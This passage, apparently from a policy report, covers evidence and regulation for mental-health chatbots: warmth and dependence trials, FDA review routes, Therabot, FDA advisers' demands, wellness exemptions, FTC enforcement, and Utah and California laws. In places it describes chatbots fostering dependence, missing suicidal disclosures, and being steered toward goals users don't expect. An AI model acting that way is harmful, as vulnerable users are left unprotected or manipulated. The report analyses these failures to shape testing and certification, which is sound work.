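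The most informative experiment so far is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted numbers inside an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or cooler. At the warm end, the model joked, talked about its feelings and behaved like a friend. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five warmth settings and to emotional or political topics. These participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

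In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. But people's attachment, as reflected in their sadness when conversations ended, grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. After four weeks, users of the warm versions were also about six points more interested in future AI companionship than users of the cool ones. Among people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

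About 23% of the month-long participants came to want the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that the warm versions caused this pattern in one extra person for every 23 who used them, or one in 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and most of these people were probably fine. Warmth made no measurable difference to loneliness, depression or anxiety. The comparison between one session and a month is weaker evidence than the other results because the two groups joined separate studies instead of being randomly assigned.

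Other controlled studies mostly find little effect on loneliness:

| Study | People and duration | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 28 days | Text or voice, and three kinds of topic, all with ChatGPT | Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than topics of their own choice |
| University of British Columbia | 296 new students, two weeks | A supportive chatbot, a fellow student or a one-sentence journal | Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness |
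| A trial of a companion chatbot | 183 people, 21 days | The chatbot or word games | No overall difference in loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming |

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by MIT and OpenAI. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier.

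The second study, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), shows most clearly what a single session can miss. Students were in a better mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, so a tester who measured mood after one conversation would have recorded a benefit. But two weeks later, the chatbot had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had. The third study, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises it, is a reason not to assume that companion chatbots are addictive.

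Longer studies report worse results for chatbots but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing about a year later. Only 439 of them answered the second survey, and the researchers did not control who used the app or how much. 404 Media reports a similar link between chatbot use and loneliness among more than 2,000 people over 12 months.

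A certifier should therefore reject any claim about dependence, loneliness or contact with other people that rests on single sessions. A testable claim might be, "After four weeks of daily use, the share of adults who want the product more but like it less is at most two percentage points higher for product X, version Y, than for a plainer version." If that share is 23% in both groups, the trial needs about 5,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming the claim. A trial of a claim about average loneliness that allows a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation needs about 1,240 per group. A developer who can't afford either trial could still get a certificate for its crisis messages, if the certificate explicitly excludes the effects of long use.

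## Clinical evidence: digital therapeutics and generative AI devices

A chatbot can handle every crisis correctly without relieving anyone's depression. If its maker claims that it treats depression, a certifier needs evidence that patients improve, normally from a clinical trial. Several therapy apps have met this requirement in the United States, although none of those described here generates its replies with AI.

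### How a therapy app reaches the US market

A digital therapeutic is software whose maker claims it treats or manages a disorder. That claim is the product's intended use, which largely determines whether the FDA reviews it. The FDA puts most of these products in class II, its middle risk tier, where they must meet "special controls", requirements specific to each type of device.

The first device of its type usually takes the De Novo route. Its manufacturer shows that special controls can manage the risks, and the FDA creates a new category that requires those controls. Later products can take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the comparison covers intended use, technology and performance, and most AI-enabled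 devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

Pear Therapeutics opened the category for psychiatric therapy in 2017 with reSET, an app for substance use disorder. The resulting rule, 21 CFR 882.5801, covers prescription software that delivers behavioural therapy for a particular condition, alongside outpatient treatment by a clinician. It has three groups of special controls:

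- Clinical data must describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and validate that model as the device delivers it.
- The manufacturer must specify the software in detail, verify and validate it, analyse its hazards, and show that it effectively carries out the therapy.
- The labels must warn that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication, and the physician's label must summarise the clinical testing.

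Motivista, an app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as a lack of motivation or pleasure, is a later product that uses the same rule. In its clearance letter of 30 July 2026, the FDA (2026) found it substantially equivalent to an existing device. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the app is for adults, as an addition to outpatient care managed by a clinician. The FDA's database entry (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026) classifies it as a therapy device "for depressive disorders", which suggests that the existing device was a depression app. A manufacturer can apparently use this route to move from one disorder to another, though the special controls still require clinical data for the new one. The review took seven and a half months, during which a chatbot developer on OpenAI's autumn 2026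 schedule would have released about six new models.

These controls don't suit generative chatbots well. An app with fixed lessons gives every patient much the same therapy, so a trial can validate it for later patients too. But a language model may deliver textbook cognitive behavioural therapy in one session and only reassurance in the next. According to the FDA's minutes of the November 2025 advisory meeting, Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, wanted experts to monitor during trials whether the dialogue stays faithful to the therapy. She also wanted a separate trial for any new therapeutic strategy that emerges.

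A chatbot for people who are not in therapy would also conflict with the required warning against standalone use, so it would probably need a De Novo decision with new controls. Diana Zuckerman told the same meeting that the 510(k) route is inappropriate for AI therapy, and that De Novo and premarket approval should require randomised trials. Her objection to 510(k) matters most for the second chatbot to seek authorisation, because its maker could claim equivalence to the first even if the two run on different language models.

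### What four products had to show

The pivotal trial is the main study supporting a manufacturer's application. The figures for reSET come from the FDA's 2017 announcement. The figures for EndeavorRx, a video game for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), come from Kollins and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Rejoyn was the first prescription digital therapeutic for major depression to reach the US market, according to pharmaphorum's *Click, Boehringer DTx for schizophrenia passes phase 3 test*.

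| Product | Participants | Comparator | Main result | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET, substance use disorder | 399 patients, 12 weeks | Usual treatment alone | 40.3% abstinent near the end, against 17.6% | None attributed to the software |
| EndeavorRx, ADHD | 348 children aged 8 to 12, four weeks | A word game | Score on a computerised attention test rose by 0.93, against 0.03 | Mild, mainly frustration and headaches |
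| Rejoyn, major depression | 386 adults on antidepressants, six weeks | A sham app | Score on a 60-point depression scale fell by about nine points, against seven | None attributed to the app |
| Motivista, schizophrenia | 457 patients, 16 weeks | A digital control app | Negative symptoms improved more than with the control | No additional known safety concerns |

The first trial had the weakest comparator. Patients knew whether they were using reSET, and those using it could also earn prizes for abstinence, so the 23-point difference reflects the effect of the whole package rather than the lessons alone.

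EndeavorRx was tested against a stricter comparator, a word game, but on a narrower endpoint. It improved children's scores on the attention test, but their parents' ratings of symptoms improved about as much with the word game. A certifier could support the claim that EndeavorRx improves attention as that test measures it, but would need other evidence to support a claim that children become noticeably easier to live with.

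In Rejoyn's trial, people using the sham app improved roughly three quarters as much as people using the real one. Time, attention and the hope of getting better can all lower a depression score. The difference of about two points between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis but reached it in an analysis of everyone randomly assigned. The FDA still cleared the app in 2024. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen complained at the advisory meeting that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence, and Rejoyn's result makes that complaint hard to dismiss.

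Motivista's trial also had a digital control app. The trial's endpoint was an interview scale for motivation and pleasure, according to Medical Device Network's *Boehringer, Click eye schizophrenia PDT approval*. Participants had an average age of 46, and 61% were men, according to Psychiatric News' *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (2026). Click Therapeutics, the app's maker, says its partner Boehringer Ingelheim is also running a study in a setting closer to ordinary care. That study could matter commercially. Bradley Karlin, of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's advisers that those who pay for care now want real-world evidence as well as randomised trials, because people soon stop using most digital tools.

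Adverse events are harder to attribute when the software generates its own text. Some participants in the reSET trial had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide, which is common in people with substance use disorders, and reviewers did not attribute these events to the software. Because the lessons were fixed, reviewers could read everything the software might have shown a patient. For a chatbot, they would have to read each patient's transcript and decide whether a particular reply had made things worse.

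### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany ties public insurance payment for health apps to evidence of their benefit. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe an app listed in the national directory of digital health applications (DiGA), and public health insurers pay for it. The app first needs European medical device certification, and its manufacturer must then show a "positive healthcare effect", which can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients manage their care. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices can list the app provisionally, usually for a year, while the manufacturer finishes a comparative study.

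In the UK, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, decides what a manufacturer may sell as a medical device, while the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what to use. NICE's standards require more evidence for a product that treats a condition than for one that only provides information. In 2023 NICE conditionally recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety, for use with support from a practitioner or therapist while the health service collected more evidence.

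A provisional listing is sensible when an app's effectiveness is uncertain, since a patient who tries an ineffective one mostly loses time. It is riskier when a chatbot's ability to detect suicidal intent is uncertain. A certifier using the German model could let a developer finish its efficacy trial after release, but should require the crisis tests beforehand.

### Therabot

Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

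Depressed participants who used Therabot improved by 6.1 points in four weeks on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. After eight weeks the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, and these are large differences for a four-week programme. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot.

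At the advisory meeting, Jacobson said the trial showed strong improvements, while Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said no high-quality evidence shows that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Their disagreement is largely about the trial's use of a waiting list as the comparison. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help. Such a trial can show that Therabot is better than nothing for people like its participants, but not how much of the benefit comes from the therapy in its replies.

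Later trials of other generative chatbots suggest that the choice of control matters. One chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a one-sentence journal did, and another no more than word games did. These results don't refute Therabot's, because neither chatbot delivered a course of therapy and neither trial was about depression. A fair test would compare Therabot with an equally friendly chatbot that leaves out the cognitive behavioural techniques.

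Safety is a separate matter because Therabot was always supervised. A classifier looked for signs of a crisis and offered ways to get help. According to the FDA's minutes, staff monitored every message and assessed a participant's risk themselves when necessary. Heinz and colleagues report that staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice.

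The trial therefore measured how safe Therabot is with a clinical team ready to intervene. If the chatbot mishandles ten disclosures and a clinician phones all ten people within the hour, the trial may still report no serious adverse events. If the product were released without the team, those people would have only the chatbot's reply. The staff were what ISO 14971 calls a risk control, so a certificate based on this trial would have to require them in the product. At the trial's rate of 28 interventions for 106 users, a million users would need about 264,000 interventions.

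Human review also lets researchers in such a trial count the crises that the classifier missed, because people read every message. Few other studies can do this, and it is normally the hardest number to get. For each intervention, the researchers could publish whether the classifier had flagged the message, what the chatbot replied, and whether the reply would have been adequate if nobody had phoned. A certifier would learn more about unsupervised safety from that record than from the absence of serious events.

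### Why symptom trials miss rare harms

Researchers choose the size of a trial according to the difference they want to detect. For an average score, a common approximation is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A medium-sized benefit, with d = 0.5, needs about 64 people per group.

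Every participant contributes a score to that calculation, but most participants never experience a rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users has about a 10% chance of including even one such case. To show that a chatbot raises the rate of a harm from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, researchers would need around 23,500 people per group, and no company will run a trial that large for every new model.

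Excluding people at high risk makes the gap wider. Investigators have to protect participants, but these exclusions remove most of the conversations in which a dangerous failure could occur. Trials also report averages. If 95 patients improve by seven points and five get worse by ten, the average is still an improvement of more than six points, and a reader who sees only the average would not know that five patients got worse.

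A trial with a few hundred people can show whether patients improve and reveal common problems such as frustration or overuse, but the limit on missed disclosures has to come from simulated conversations.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA presented its advisers with a hypothetical prescription app. According to the FDA's summary, the app would imitate a human therapist and be a standalone treatment for patients aged 22 and older. The scenario included a hypothetical patient who has a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, is often tearful under growing stress, and has repeatedly refused therapy but will try an app.

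The advisers saw benefits, including earlier access to care and help for patients in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the app, partly because substance use or a metabolic illness can cause the same symptoms. The clinician and patient should also agree in advance what to do if things get worse. The app might include a button that lets the patient get further help with a single tap.

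The committee asked for trials with comparators beyond waiting lists and as few exclusions as possible. In addition to symptom scores, trials should measure how well patients function in daily life, what patients report themselves, and the false-negative rate for safety events (the share of real emergencies the device misses). According to the FDA's minutes, evaluation should also proceed in steps, starting with a clinician overseeing the device.

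The false-negative rate is the most useful of these for a certifier and the hardest to measure in a trial. Perhaps 15 participants will disclose suicidal intent, and even if the app catches all 15, its false-negative rate could still be as high as 18%. Fewer exclusions would help, because more participants would have emergencies for the app to catch or miss. But that is ethical only if staff watch closely, which has the same drawback it had for Therabot. The practical solution is to estimate the rate mostly from simulated conversations and use the trial to check that real disclosures resemble them.

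The FDA then asked about bolder versions of the same product, and the advisers raised their demands each time.

| Version | What worried the advisers | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis of major depression | Use by people it is not meant for | Mild cases only, a check of the diagnosis, results equivalent to supervised use, long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, and makes the diagnosis itself | Missed physical illness, other disorders or suicidality | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, a way to stop or escalate when uncertain |
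| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | More ways to get the diagnosis wrong | A very high standard of evidence, several layers of assessment, strong monitoring in real use |
| For patients aged 21 and under | Developing brains, varying maturity, family conflict, too much screen time | Large paediatric trials with specialists, a design for each age group, continuous clinician oversight |

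Showing "results equivalent to supervised use" would require a large trial, again with about 1,240 people per group to rule out a disadvantage of a tenth of a standard deviation. Even then, equal average symptoms would not prove equal safety, because a supervising clinician matters most in the few conversations that go badly wrong.

The committee strongly disliked the idea of over-the-counter or autonomous products for minors. It also worried that poorer children would get a chatbot while others saw a clinician. Abrams wanted autonomous therapy tools kept from children and adolescents until trials had proved them safe and effective in adults.

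Jacobson warned against rules that allow only prescription products for single diagnoses, because many patients have several disorders and the public already uses unregulated chatbots. He has a point, since a ban on untested therapy apps would not send those users to a therapist. But that is not a reason to lower the standard for claiming to treat depression. A certifier can require the general-purpose chatbots that teenagers already use to handle crises safely, without relaxing the trial requirement for companies that claim a treatment effect.

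According to Moen, the FDA had not followed its first mental health meeting with public guidance or a second meeting by the end of September 2026. Its next public step was a paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices.

### Martin on the FDA's risk grid

That paper, which the FDA published for discussion on 18 August 2026, places each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows how independently the function acts, and the other shows how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

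Innolitics sets out four levels on the activity axis: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The agency's examples show that information alone can be risky. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

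If a therapy app were talking to Martin, the 52-year-old with the hidden plan, its functions might fall on the grid as follows.

| What the app does | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why alcohol disturbs sleep | Non-directive information | Usually limited |
| Tells Martin to stop drinking tonight | Directs an action | Possibly severe, because sudden withdrawal can cause seizures in heavy drinkers |
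| Asks about danger and tells him to call a crisis line | Directs an action | Severe |
| Alerts a clinician, who decides whether to phone him | Action under supervision | Severe |
| Calls an ambulance itself | Autonomous action | Severe |

The example claim about crisis contacts belongs in the third row. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move it, because the FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. The opening of the conversation, which is only about sleep, would not move it either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is asking about, among other cases, conversations that become more directive as they go on. A developer would have to choose the app's row based on where a conversation with somebody like Martin can realistically lead.

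The grid handles omissions less well. When a chatbot answers Martin's hint by saying how nice it will be for his sister to have her Sundays back, the reply, taken alone, is non-directive, yet it is the most dangerous one in the conversation. The FDA partly covers this by counting failures to escalate as well as excessive escalation. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists delayed care as a harm of the first, and unnecessary care, anxiety and declining trust as harms of the second. A developer should therefore place the function "recognise and respond to suicidal intent" on the grid, whether or not a given reply performs it.

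### Ten things to benchmark

The competency-based assessment that the FDA is considering would start with benchmarking, meaning large-scale tests of the finished device without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The last column applies them to a therapy chatbot.

| Element | What testers could try |
|---|---|
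| Recognising danger and escalating | Martin's hint at turn nine, and a user who is only sad |
| Staying within scope | A user who pleads with the chatbot to change their medication |
| Admitting uncertainty | A question on which the research disagrees |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether a technique suits somebody with psychosis |
| Gathering information | Whether the chatbot asks about plans, past attempts and support |
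| Working with numbers | Whether it adds up a PHQ-9 score correctly |
| Communicating clearly | Whether a poor reader understands the crisis message |
| Robustness | The same disclosure in many wordings, repeatedly and late in a long conversation |
| Performance across groups | Dialects, ages and levels of literacy |
| Acting through other software | Whether it notices that an alert to a clinician failed to send |

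Existing test sets cover some of this. K-Bench's weakest area, risk exploration, corresponds to gathering information. The FDA would also count needless refusals as failures, so a chatbot could not pass by sending every difficult user away. The list is useful mainly because it separates these abilities. If each element has its own pass mark, a developer could not use excellent clinical knowledge scores to make up for missed emergencies.

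### Five ways to confirm the result

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use, so the FDA adds clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists its five forms in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

1. In retrospective evaluation, the device responds to records of real patients. For a chatbot, this works for one reply at a time. Once its reply differs from what the patient originally received, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits.
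2. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care, but its outputs stay hidden. A chatbot could listen in on a text-based crisis service and record when it would have escalated. It never gets to influence the conversation, so its own earlier mistakes cannot make later ones more likely, as they can in use.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical schools. The usability test with actors playing Martin is of this kind.
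4. In clinician adjudication, experts judge the device's performance on real cases. The three Stanford psychiatrists, who hardly agreed on anything, show what can go wrong without precise rules.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the device and researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The agency says a prospective study might not always be necessary. That seems right for software that only helps a clinician write notes. A claim to treat depression is different, because no expert can tell from a transcript whether the patient felt better a month later, and the first four forms do not follow patients.

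The choice of comparator is also open. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests a panel of clinicians whose consensus represents the standard of care, or a median clinician in practice. Matching the median clinician seems reasonable for the overall quality of replies, but it would be a poor standard for disclosing lethal doses, which nearly every clinician avoids entirely. The agency concedes that some of these studies may be too small to judge by the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how large they should be.

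### Replies to the paper

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. Lawyers who spoke to MedTech Dive considered the paper a frank admission that generative AI does not fit the existing framework. One of them, Kayla Cristales, called the technology "a totally different beast".

Business broadly supports the grid but wants to limit how the FDA uses it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, asks for objective criteria and worked examples so that companies place similar products consistently. It is concerned that abrupt jumps in requirements between neighbouring regions of the grid would encourage manufacturers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. It also wants the grid to guide how much evidence a device needs, but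 not to determine the device's legal class or route to market.

The Chamber opposes any presumption that a tool is riskier because patients use it. The FDA is considering one because patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. The Chamber would instead look at how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it and how urgent the situation is. Under either approach, Martin's use of a therapy chatbot would count as higher risk, because he is alone with it and may act the same night. The results would differ for an app that prepares questions for his next appointment, and there the Chamber's test seems fairer.

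The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to the word "competency", because it implies a general, human-like ability, and asks for tests of specific tasks instead. Its list of tasks, which includes gathering information and recognising when to escalate, overlaps heavily with the FDA's ten elements, so the dispute is partly about wording. The wording still matters, since a medical exam works partly because a doctor who passes it has also spent years with patients. The models that Bean and colleagues tested could do well on exam questions and still fail their users. A certificate should therefore name the tasks it covers and not call a chatbot competent.

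Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, criticises the paper for not mentioning neurodivergent users. An autistic person might disclose a suicide plan in a flat, factual tone that a chatbot interprets as calm. The element on performance across groups could easily include such users, but someone would have to write vignettes about them, and a manufacturer free to choose the groups may not think to include them.

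Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) leaves three larger questions open: which products count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid requires, and how the grid relates to the three device classes. The maker of a therapy app can therefore tell that its product ranks high on the grid, but not whether it needs 200 trial participants or 2,000.

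Answers may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later. Meanwhile, the FDA's decisions on individual products set the precedents. The first authorisation of a generative therapy chatbot will probably do more to define the required evidence than the paper has, because its special controls would bind every later product of the same type.

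## Wellness apps, consumer law and voluntary badges

A company that doesn't want to run a clinical trial can stop claiming that its chatbot treats depression and offer it as help with stress instead. The FDA usually won't regulate it then, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

### Staying outside device review

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January, allows this. It covers a product if the maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and other people. The FDA does not plan to examine such products, even to find out whether they are medical devices. Whether a product counts as intended only for general wellness depends largely on how its maker words the claim.

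| Claim | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or helps manage stress | Wellness |
| Tracks sleep trends | Wellness |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Wellness, although it names a condition |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Outside the policy |
| Treats an eating disorder, such as anorexia | Outside the policy |

In 2016, Congress excluded software that only promotes general health from the definition of a medical device. Software that links healthy habits to a disease can be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. A company that names a disease has to use one of two set phrases, "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with". It also needs generally accepted science that connects the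 habit to the disease. Because that evidence is about the habit rather than the product, a company can cite research that sleep helps people with anxiety even if nobody has shown that its app improves anyone's sleep. The FDA warns that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

The law firm Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, describes the January revision as somewhat more flexible but not a wholesale change. Much of the detail concerns wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, but one of the rules discussed there could do harm if the FDA applied it to chatbots. Under that rule, a product stops being a wellness product if it refers to specific diseases or prompts the user to take a specific clinical action. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that tells a user he may be depressed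 and should go to an emergency department would lose its wellness status, while one that only exchanges pleasantries would keep it. The FDA probably does not intend this, but it could remove the doubt by stating that crisis referrals never affect a product's wellness status.

Martin's conversation also begins with a complaint about sleep, so an app that claims only to help with sleep could end up talking to him even though no regulator has looked at how it handles a suicide plan.

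### Is a wellness chatbot low risk?

The FDA's test for low risk suits physical products better than conversation. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, as lasers can. None of the policy's nine worked examples is a chatbot. The FDA also recommends checking whether the agency already regulates products of the same type. It does regulate therapy apps, but a company can argue that its chatbot isn't one because it makes no therapy claim. The wording of the claim then also determines whether the chatbot counts as low risk.

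Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist, defended this arrangement at the November 2025 advisory meeting on behalf of Slingshot AI. The company makes Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems that runs on a model built for psychology. According to the FDA's minutes, Hull argued that people are turning to generative AI because they can't get other help, and that a well-designed product can offer them real benefits at low risk. He thought existing FDA frameworks deal with the major risks and asked the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can remain low risk. When John Torous, a committee member, asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated disclosures, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must combine it with professional care.

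Diana Zuckerman considers the distinction flawed. She told the committee that the two categories overlap and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The app's legal status doesn't change when that happens. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described the same grey area, in which companies market a product one way and people use it as a mental health tool.

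Hull and Zuckerman could both be right about Ash. If its users matched OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, 150 of every 100,000 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, while the rest might get useful advice on problems such as an argument with a partner. But the average risk across all users would be a poor measure of the risk to those 150, and an app for people under stress probably attracts a higher proportion of such users than ChatGPT does.

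Disclosures are a weak answer to Zuckerman. Most adults in KFF's survey who had sought mental health information from AI did not follow up with a professional, so many users will probably ignore an instruction to use the app alongside professional care. But her argument does not require every stress app to run a depression trial. She describes the risk of a crisis, and a certifier can test how any chatbot handles one, whatever its maker claims. If Ash handles crises well, such a test would be a small burden on Slingshot.

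### What advertising law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can act against an app that the FDA leaves alone. US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. For health benefits, the FTC expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, which generally means randomised controlled trials in people. The FDA can therefore treat "helps you manage stress" as a harmless wellness claim even when the FTC would expect a trial to support it. A safety claim such as "safe for people in crisis" also needs evidence.

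The FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC put it at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch. The company paid no fine, though the proposed order required it to stop advertising the product's accuracy, notify customers and submit to monitoring. A chatbot developer that advertises a benchmark score could have the same problem if the test conversations were much easier than real ones. The FTC also acted against DoNotPay for promoting a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional. A company that advertises a robot therapist would be making a similar claim.

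The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI therapy claim so far. One of its staff lawyers, Michael Atleson, warned companies that "your therapy bots aren't licensed psychologists", as quoted in the blog post *Succor borne every minute*. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) mentions a 67-page complaint about companion apps, but this appears to be a request for the FTC to act rather than a case brought by the agency. At the end of September 2026, CNBC reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over consumer and safety risks. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) adds that the agency was preparing requests for documents and executives' testimony.

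It is difficult to predict how strictly the FTC will enforce consumer law. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Mondaq, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes a later case, over an advertising service, as proof that the agency will still pursue deceptive AI claims. The FTC also still polices health claims in general, and in June 2026 it sued a supplement company over its health claims (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026).

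A newer FTC proposal, from July 2026, might affect safety features directly. It would treat steering a model towards goals that users don't expect as likely deception, unless the developer clearly discloses it. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that such steering is editing protected by the US Constitution. Making a chatbot withhold information about lethal doses is also steering, in a sense, although most users would probably expect this. A developer could reduce the legal risk by publishing its behavioural specification, which a certifier needs anyway.

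Advertising law is a limited safety test because it covers only what a company claims. A developer that makes no claims about crises does not have to substantiate anything about them. Even when a company does make a claim, nobody checks the evidence until the FTC or a court asks for it, which may be after people have been harmed.

### Utah, California and Illinois

Some states go further and regulate the chatbot's behaviour. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, took effect in May 2025. It covers generative chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help manage a condition, or if "a reasonable person would believe" that they can, so a disclaimer may not be enough to escape the law. Apps that only play scripted meditations are exempt.

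Every supplier has to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising for other products. A violation can cost up to $2,500. A supplier can also qualify for a legal defence by meeting several further requirements. It must write a policy that describes 15 procedures, including how it tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests have to ensure that the chatbot's output "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist poses to a client. The supplier must also involve licensed therapists, have a way to respond in real time to acute danger, keep records of its models and training data, and file the policy with the state's consumer protection division. It must have complied with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

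This is the most demanding safety comparison in any of the three laws, and Utah leaves the method to the supplier. No finite test can show that one risk is no greater than another, so the supplier has to choose a margin. Suppose therapists mishandle 2% of disclosures. To have an 80% chance of confirming that an equally good chatbot is at most one percentage point worse, a supplier would need about 2,400 test conversations with the chatbot and 2,400 with therapists. Few companies will pay therapists for that many conversations, and the law sets no sample size, does not require the supplier to file its results, and accepts internal audits. A supplier could run 50 conversations, judge the result reassuring and file its policy, and nobody outside the company would see how weak the evidence was until a case began.

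The defence also applies only to allegations under two provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, such as practising without a licence. It would not apply if Martin died and his sister sued the company for negligence.

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. These counts will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports 10,000 referrals may have referred nearly everyone in danger, or it may have missed half of them and sent thousands of hotline numbers to people who were only sad. The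 state would need to know how many disclosures the chatbot missed to tell these cases apart, and the law does not require operators to report that number.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue the operator. Mills points out that such lawsuits do not have to wait for a regulator. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots face private lawsuits too. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* covers one that accuses OpenAI of breaking California law through ChatGPT's advice on a man's mental health treatment.

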